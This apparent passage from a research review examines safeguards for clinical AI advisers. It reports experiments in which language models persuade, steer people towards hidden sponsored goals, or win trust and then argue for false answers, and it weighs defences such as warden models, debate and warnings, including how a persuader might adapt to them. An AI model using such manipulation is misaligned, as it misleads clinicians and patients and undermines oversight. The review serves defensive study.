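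Reviewers who check carefully can also make few changes. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed an average of 8.3% of the AI's text across 24 cases, but reviewing took as long as before because they still verified everything. Other clinicians edit heavily. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that, across 62,811 sections of medical notes, clinicians deleted about 3.4 sentences per section and added 2.6. These figures don't measure whether reviewers changed wrong drafts more than right ones. A hospital could find out by giving reviewers test cases with known errors, as Qazi and colleagues did with physicians.

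### The reviewer as a target

The AI can also end up influencing the mediator, even if nobody intends it. Knowtex uses clinicians' corrections to train its system and adapts the drafts to each clinician's past edits. This makes sense if clinicians correct every mistake, but if a clinician regularly overlooks a certain kind of plausible error, their corrections won't train the system to stop making it. Over time, the drafts could become more likely to pass that clinician's review without becoming more accurate.

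Mediation also concentrates influence, because anyone who misleads a team that screens alerts for 21 hospitals affects all of them. Practice Fusion's opioid alert had to influence thousands of doctors separately, and some ignored it. But a hospital group can train and audit a small team much more thoroughly than thousands of doctors, and mediation is safer only if the group does so.

### Staff time and responsibility

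Kaiser's program needs a rapid-response nurse on duty at each hospital at all times. Covering one post takes at least four full-time nurses, so 21 hospitals need nearly 90, in addition to the remote team. Kaiser may have already employed some of them, and the expense is easy to justify if the program prevents hundreds of deaths a year. But Escobar warns that many hospitals could not afford a similar arrangement, because Kaiser spreads the cost of its remote nurses over all its hospitals.

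Staff also need protected time. WellSpan, another American hospital group, first used on-site nurses to respond to sepsis alerts. According to AHRQ, a US government health agency, deaths fell, but the improvement did not last once the nurses took on other duties. WellSpan then moved the screening to remote nurses.

Having doctors review AI drafts does not necessarily save time either. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small randomised trial in Kyoto, doctors who edited AI drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute faster than doctors who wrote their own, but the difference could be due to chance. They took longer on referral letters.

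*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation* describes an "accountability paradox" in which physicians have to check all of an AI's draft, even when it is accurate, because they remain responsible for the text. The time a draft saves then depends partly on how much checking the physician skips. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* notes that regulators expect clinicians to oversee AI and answer for the result, but that researchers have rarely studied how clinicians supervise it.

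Mediation can also make it less clear who is responsible for a mistake. At Duke, the emergency doctor officially made every decision, but a nurse who waited for more information before calling could delay treatment. Some doctors worried about being sued if they declined to treat a patient after a call and the patient then developed sepsis. That fear gives doctors a reason to accept an alert they disagree with, which is the kind of influence mediation is meant to reduce. In the Boston study, when a trainee saw the patient, AMIE's conversation went to the trainee, not to the senior doctor who had to oversee the plan.

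A hospital could make responsibility clearer by recording the AI's original output, what the mediator passed on and when, and what the doctor decided. After a missed case of sepsis, the record would show whether the model had failed to flag the patient, the nurse had held back the alert, or the doctor had rejected it. The hospital could also use these records to calculate what share of right alerts and what share of wrong alerts mediators passed on.

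## How these designs hold up when the AI is trying to persuade

A persuasive AI is one trained or instructed to move its user towards a particular belief or choice. In the main experiments on such systems, members of the public discussed politics, money, shopping or health with an AI. Clinicians may respond differently, but these experiments give a good idea of how much a persuasive AI can influence people and which defences reduce that influence.

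### How well conversational AI persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political statement, chatted with a language model that tried to change their view, and rated the statement again. The conversations averaged nine minutes and covered 707 issues. The 19 models ranged from one small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which newer models have since overtaken.

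Conversations with the AI moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with no persuasive conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The table shows how much each change to the AI added to the effect.

| Change to the AI | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| Writing at least 12 replies and sending the one that a second model predicts will persuade best (open models) | 2.3 points |
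| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| OpenAI's retraining of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.5 points |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 points |

Choosing among candidate replies made a small open model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so someone who wants to use AI to persuade people does not need a leading laboratory's resources.

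The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but those claims were also less accurate. An automated fact-checker, which the researchers validated against professionals, rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered its accuracy from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. But the false claims may not have made the models more persuasive, since telling one model to invent facts had no such effect. An AI that used only well-chosen true facts might be just as persuasive.

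Newer models are also more persuasive than human experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win cash bonuses. AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

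The results for health are weaker. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind's tests of its own Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, America and India. Some participants talked to the model about a policy, an investment or a food supplement, and others read cards that also favoured one side. On policy and investments, Gemini generally changed more minds than the cards did. In the supplement task, people had to weigh effectiveness against side effects. Among those who had preferred the other supplement, Gemini changed more minds than the cards only when it was instructed to use manipulative tactics. When it was given only a hidden goal, it was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had. It also had no significant effect on whether people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the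 supplement.

Choosing between two invented supplements differs a lot from diagnosing a patient. Clinicians have training and can check the patient's chart, but they ask for advice when they are unsure, which is when people are easiest to persuade.

### How a persuader differs from a faulty tool

Unlike a faulty tool, an AI that is trying to persuade can give wrong advice only in the cases that matter to its goal. Suppose that it is right in 95 cases out of 100 and deliberately wrong in the five most serious ones, and that a wrong answer does 20 units of harm in each of those five cases and 1 unit in each of the others. As in the earlier switching example, the clinician alone is right in 70% of cases, and this rate is the same for serious and less serious cases.

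| What the clinician does | Right answers | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 70 | 58.5 |
| Always follows an adviser whose five errors fall at random | 95 | 9.8 |
| Always follows the persuader | 95 | 100 |
| Makes 60% of the possible helpful switches and 30% of the harmful ones | 86 | 62.4 |
| Does the same, but decides the five serious cases alone | 87 | 41.4 |

The persuasive AI's advice looks excellent on average, but a clinician who always follows it does more harm than one who works alone. Even a clinician who resists 70% of the bad advice does slightly worse than they would without AI.

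The last row suggests that having clinicians make the most serious decisions without the AI would limit the harm from manipulation without anyone having to detect it. But if the AI were honest and made five random errors, with the same switching rates, this rule would raise the harm from 27 to 43, because clinicians would lose good advice where it was most useful. The hospital would also need to know in advance which cases are serious.

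A persuader can also earn trust with honest answers and then exploit it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 123 students answer 30 difficult two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. The students then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer.

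When GPT-4.5 had been honest in the first four conversations and argued for a false answer in the fifth, it succeeded 96% of the time. That figure comes from only 24 conversations, on questions where the students had been least confident. Students switching at random would have changed their answer about 40% of the time. When GPT-4.5 had argued for the wrong answer in all of the first four conversations, it still succeeded 61% of the time in the fifth.

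The students had at least learned to trust the unreliable adviser less. In later experiments without feedback, people followed a consistently wrong adviser 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%, so being right did not make an adviser more influential. Clinicians often find out late, or never, whether advice was right.

The students also couldn't tell whether the wrong advice was accidental or deliberate. They rated "made errors" and "intentionally instructed to argue for an incorrect answer" as almost equally good explanations for it, although GPT-4.5 had been instructed to mislead them. A clinician who notices a wrong recommendation may likewise report it as a bug and keep trusting the system's other recommendations.

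A persuader can also respond to the user's objections. In the 2025 political experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Knowing the user's background mattered much less (see the table of changes). A persuader may therefore benefit more from knowing what a clinician is thinking than from having a profile of the clinician.

Finally, an AI can hide that it is trying to persuade. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people using the search page, which ranked these books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide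 its intent, that share fell by a third, to 40.7%, but people correctly identified the promoted books less than 10% of the time.

### Which designs depend on the adviser's honesty

A conclusion below is "tested" if someone has tried the design, or a similar one, on people advised by an AI with a hidden aim. It is "inferred" if it rests on argument and on experiments in which the AI's errors were accidental.

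**Descriptive wording (inferred).** In the hotline experiment, clinicians followed a biased AI's recommendations but not its flags, perhaps because it flagged too many calls. A persuasive AI could flag fewer cases and choose which true findings to mention, so descriptive wording works only if the AI doesn't leave out findings that matter. The design is safer if someone other than the AI writes the descriptions. In one version of the shopping experiment, the chatbot showed the sponsored books first but used the catalogue's descriptions, and 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book. This was not a full test, because that chatbot had no instructions to persuade, but it suggests that most of the influence came from what the model wrote, not from the order of the books.

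**Committing first (partly tested).** Recording an answer before seeing the advice does not depend on the adviser's honesty, but it offers little protection once the conversation starts. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, all the students committed to an answer before talking to GPT-4.5. In their first conversation, on questions where they were typically around 90% confident, the model talked them out of a right answer 61% of the time. The questions were designed to mislead intuition, so a doctor's confidence in a familiar diagnosis may be more justified. The experiment also had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show whether committing helped a little.

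Hiding the clinician's answer from the AI would matter more if the AI were trying to persuade than if it were honest. If clinicians paste in their diagnosis and reasoning, as they did in one of the trials of GPT-4, a persuasive AI learns in which cases it could change their minds and which argument it has to rebut. If the software stores the AI's answer before the AI sees the clinician's, the AI has to choose where to give wrong answers without that information. This argument is an inference.

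**Explanations (tested).** How well explanations work depends heavily on the adviser's honesty, because the adviser chooses the reasons. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found that people trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as right answers with honest ones. In the skin-diagnosis experiment by Xu and colleagues, written explanations that were not meant to deceive still weakened the link between lay people's confidence and their accuracy when the AI was wrong. An AI that is trying to persuade also has no reason to mention facts in the patient's chart that count against its advice.

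**Confidence display (inferred).** A confidence figure offers no protection if it comes from the AI that is trying to persuade the clinician. Even an accurate figure calculated by the hospital can mislead. In the 100-case example, the hospital would correctly report that the adviser is right 95% of the time, which would reassure clinicians in the five serious cases too. The hospital would need a separate figure for each type of decision, and for rare decisions it would have few cases to calculate one from.

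**Friction (partly tested).** A hard stop gives power to whoever writes the rule, so we can infer that it would make a persuader stronger. Forcing functions don't rely on the adviser's honesty, but the one direct test found no clear benefit. *AI Watchdog* had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with chatbots that flattered them, promoted brands or steered them in other ways. Participants followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations with no protection and 63.0% when warnings required them to write a response, a difference that could be due to chance. Teaching people about such tactics beforehand did not significantly help either, with or without a required response.

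**Background checking (inferred).** A checker that comments only on likely errors has few chances to persuade. But one designed to persuade could show a green tick for every prescription of its sponsor's drug and a yellow alert for rival drugs. Clinicians in Kenya at least partly followed most of the unsafe red alerts they received, so their judgment might not protect them much from biased alerts. A checker that is independent of the advising AI is a defence against that AI, and researchers have tested this use.

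**Human mediation (inferred).** A mediator keeps the doctor from seeing the AI's wording, which is much of what makes conversational AI persuasive, but the AI could still fool the mediator. Mediators are probably safest if they read a short, fixed output and don't chat with the AI. They also need to learn what happened to the patients. A team that sees thousands of outputs but never the outcomes may be no better at spotting a dishonest adviser than the people in Jones and colleagues' study who received no feedback.

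**Disclosure of sponsors (tested).** In the shopping experiment, some people saw a warning that the chatbot would promote certain books, each of which carried a "Sponsored" label. They chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time, compared with 61.2% without the disclosure, a difference that was not significant. Doctors might react more strongly to a drug company's name than shoppers do to a generic label. But disclosure also depends on the vendor's honesty, as the unbranded opioid alert showed. It can also backfire. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found people sometimes feel more pressure to follow advice after learning of a reason to distrust it.

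### Warnings and second models

Some other defences have done better in direct tests, the simplest being a warning before the conversation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. All the participants then discussed politics with a model that was trying to change their views. In one of the two experiments, also telling some people which way the model would argue made no significant difference.

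Smith and colleagues built DISARM, an interface that labels manipulative replies as they appear. It names the tactic, such as flattery or false urgency, explains how it could influence the user, and identifies the hidden incentive behind it. They tested it on 488 people who asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden goal.

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) used a second language model as a "warden" that read the user's conversation with the AI and privately advised the user when it detected possible manipulation. The warden could not block anything. The 120 participants chose a job candidate, an investment and a business strategy, and decided how much access to give a coding assistant. For each person, the AI was hostile in two of these tasks and honest in the other two.

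| Defence | What the researchers measured | Effect | Effect on good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning beforehand (Orchinik and Rand) | Shift in political opinion | 48% smaller | Not measured |
| Warning when a tactic appears, with no response required (*AI Watchdog*) | Steered recommendations followed | 71.7% to 53.7% | Not measured |
| Live labels for tactics and incentives (Smith and colleagues) | Shift towards the hidden goal | 78% smaller | Not measured |
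| Second model as warden (Wachowiak and colleagues) | Hostile AI got its way | 65.4% to 30.4% | Followed 8.6 points less often |

These percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because the tasks and measures differ. In the political experiments, for example, the warning reduced the average shift by only about two points out of 100.

Only the warden experiment also included honest advisers, so only it can show whether people became more discerning or just warier. They became more discerning, since the warden reduced the hostile AI's success by four times as much as the honest AI's. But most advice in a hospital is presumably honest, so even a small drop in the honest AI's success would affect many decisions. If a manipulated decision and a rejected piece of good advice did equal harm, the warden would be worthwhile only if the AI were hostile in at least about one decision in five.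 If it were hostile in one decision in 100, a manipulated decision would have to do about 24 times as much harm as a rejected piece of good advice for the warden to be worthwhile.

That calculation may understate the warden's value. In the coding task, people who rejected the honest AI's request for access to a folder usually offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading a single file. The warden was less useful when people chose between job candidates. It reduced the hostile AI's success by 19 points, which was not significant, and it often mistook an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. Comparing two treatments also involves discussing strengths and weaknesses, so a medical warden might raise many false alarms.

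Warnings triggered by recognisable tactics have a further weakness, because those tactics may not be what persuades people. In the political part of Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies when told to, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. It was not significantly more effective when told to use them. DISARM or a similar system would have little to label if an AI calmly listed facts in favour of one drug.

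People can also be protected from manipulation they don't recognise. In *AI Watchdog*, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative reply, yet simple warnings shown as the tactics appeared reduced how often they complied. But the paper also describes an experiment in which shoppers who noticed that an assistant was steering them still often chose the promoted product.

### Limits on length, and fact-checking

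In the contest with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues tested a defence that requires no detection. They limited the AI to roughly the debaters' pace, about 50 words every minute and a half. Normally, it wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly. The limit cut the AI's effect on opinion by about 30%, and it then did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The experiment changed length and speed together, so either might have been responsible.

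A hospital could easily limit the length of an AI's replies without knowing the AI's aims. Clinicians are short of time, so they might prefer shorter replies. But a limit would also cut useful detail from honest advice, and the shortened replies were still as persuasive as an elite debater.

Fact-checking has less direct support. The fact-checker in the 2025 political experiments measured the models' accuracy, but participants never saw its ratings. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which live monitoring of claims helped people tell true from false, but a monitor that made mistakes steered them away from accurate information. In medicine, fact-checking would catch an invented trial or a wrong dose, but not a one-sided selection of real trials. Catching that would require checking for evidence the adviser left out.

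### Letting two models argue

Debate is one way to find out what an AI adviser has left out. Two AI models defend opposite answers, so each can strengthen its case by pointing out what the other omitted. A person or another model then judges which answer is right.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on science and technology topics that few of them knew well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison condition, people questioned a single model that argued for one statement, which was true half the time.

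| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final accuracy was only slightly better than chance. But *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found the same pattern with claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single AI adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate also made people less likely to abandon a correct belief.

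The judge in a debate does not need to know which model is lying or whether either has a sponsor, but the two sides must have opposing goals. A vendor that supplied both debaters could weaken the case against its preferred drug. Debate also suits a choice between two treatments better than an open diagnosis, where both debaters could defend wrong answers and leave out the right one.

Replacing the human judge with a cheaper AI does not work reliably. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Groups of human judges did better than groups of AI judges. Taking a weighted vote among people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but it would be impractical for a hospital to convene a group for every prescription.

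### Should the model change instead?

The strongest objection to these defences is that they are weak compared with changing the AI or its owner's incentives. In the shopping experiment, labelling the sponsored books reduced the share of people who chose one by about six percentage points, while leaving out the chatbot's instructions to persuade reduced it by 34 points. A company can remove such instructions quickly. Similarly, if Practice Fusion had not been able to sell influence over its alerts, doctors would not have had to resist the one about opioids.

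The objection also applies to accidental influence. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute overreliance partly to the behavior of language models, including their tendency to agree with the user. A developer can reduce such behavior for all users at once, whereas an interface has to counteract it in every conversation.

The main reply is that a hospital usually can't verify a model's aims, because the owner may conceal them and training can produce aims the owner did not intend. This reply applies to any defence that works without knowing those aims, such as a length limit, a sealed first answer or a debate between opposed models. A warden must be able to notice manipulation, but it can be less capable than the AI it watches. In simulated conversations, wardens much weaker than the hostile AI still reduced its success by 21 points on average.

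This reply assumes that somebody other than the persuader controls the interface. Practice Fusion designed both the opioid alert and the screen on which it appeared, and would have had little reason to add a safeguard against its own alert. A hospital that buys its records software and its AI from one company faces a similar problem, unless its contract lets it store the AI's original output and run its own checks. A vendor may need a legal or commercial reason to allow changes to the interface, so changing the interface is less separate from changing the owner's incentives than the objection suggests.

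A persuasive AI could also adapt to these defences. None of the warning systems was tested against an AI that had trained against it, and Carro and colleagues cite research in which models trained through debate learned to exploit a weaker AI judge. The debaters who lost to AI had two four-hour sessions to practise against it before their second attempt. A fair test of a defence would let the persuasive AI practise against it too, then measure how often clinicians accepted that AI's bad advice and how often they still accepted good advice from an honest AI.
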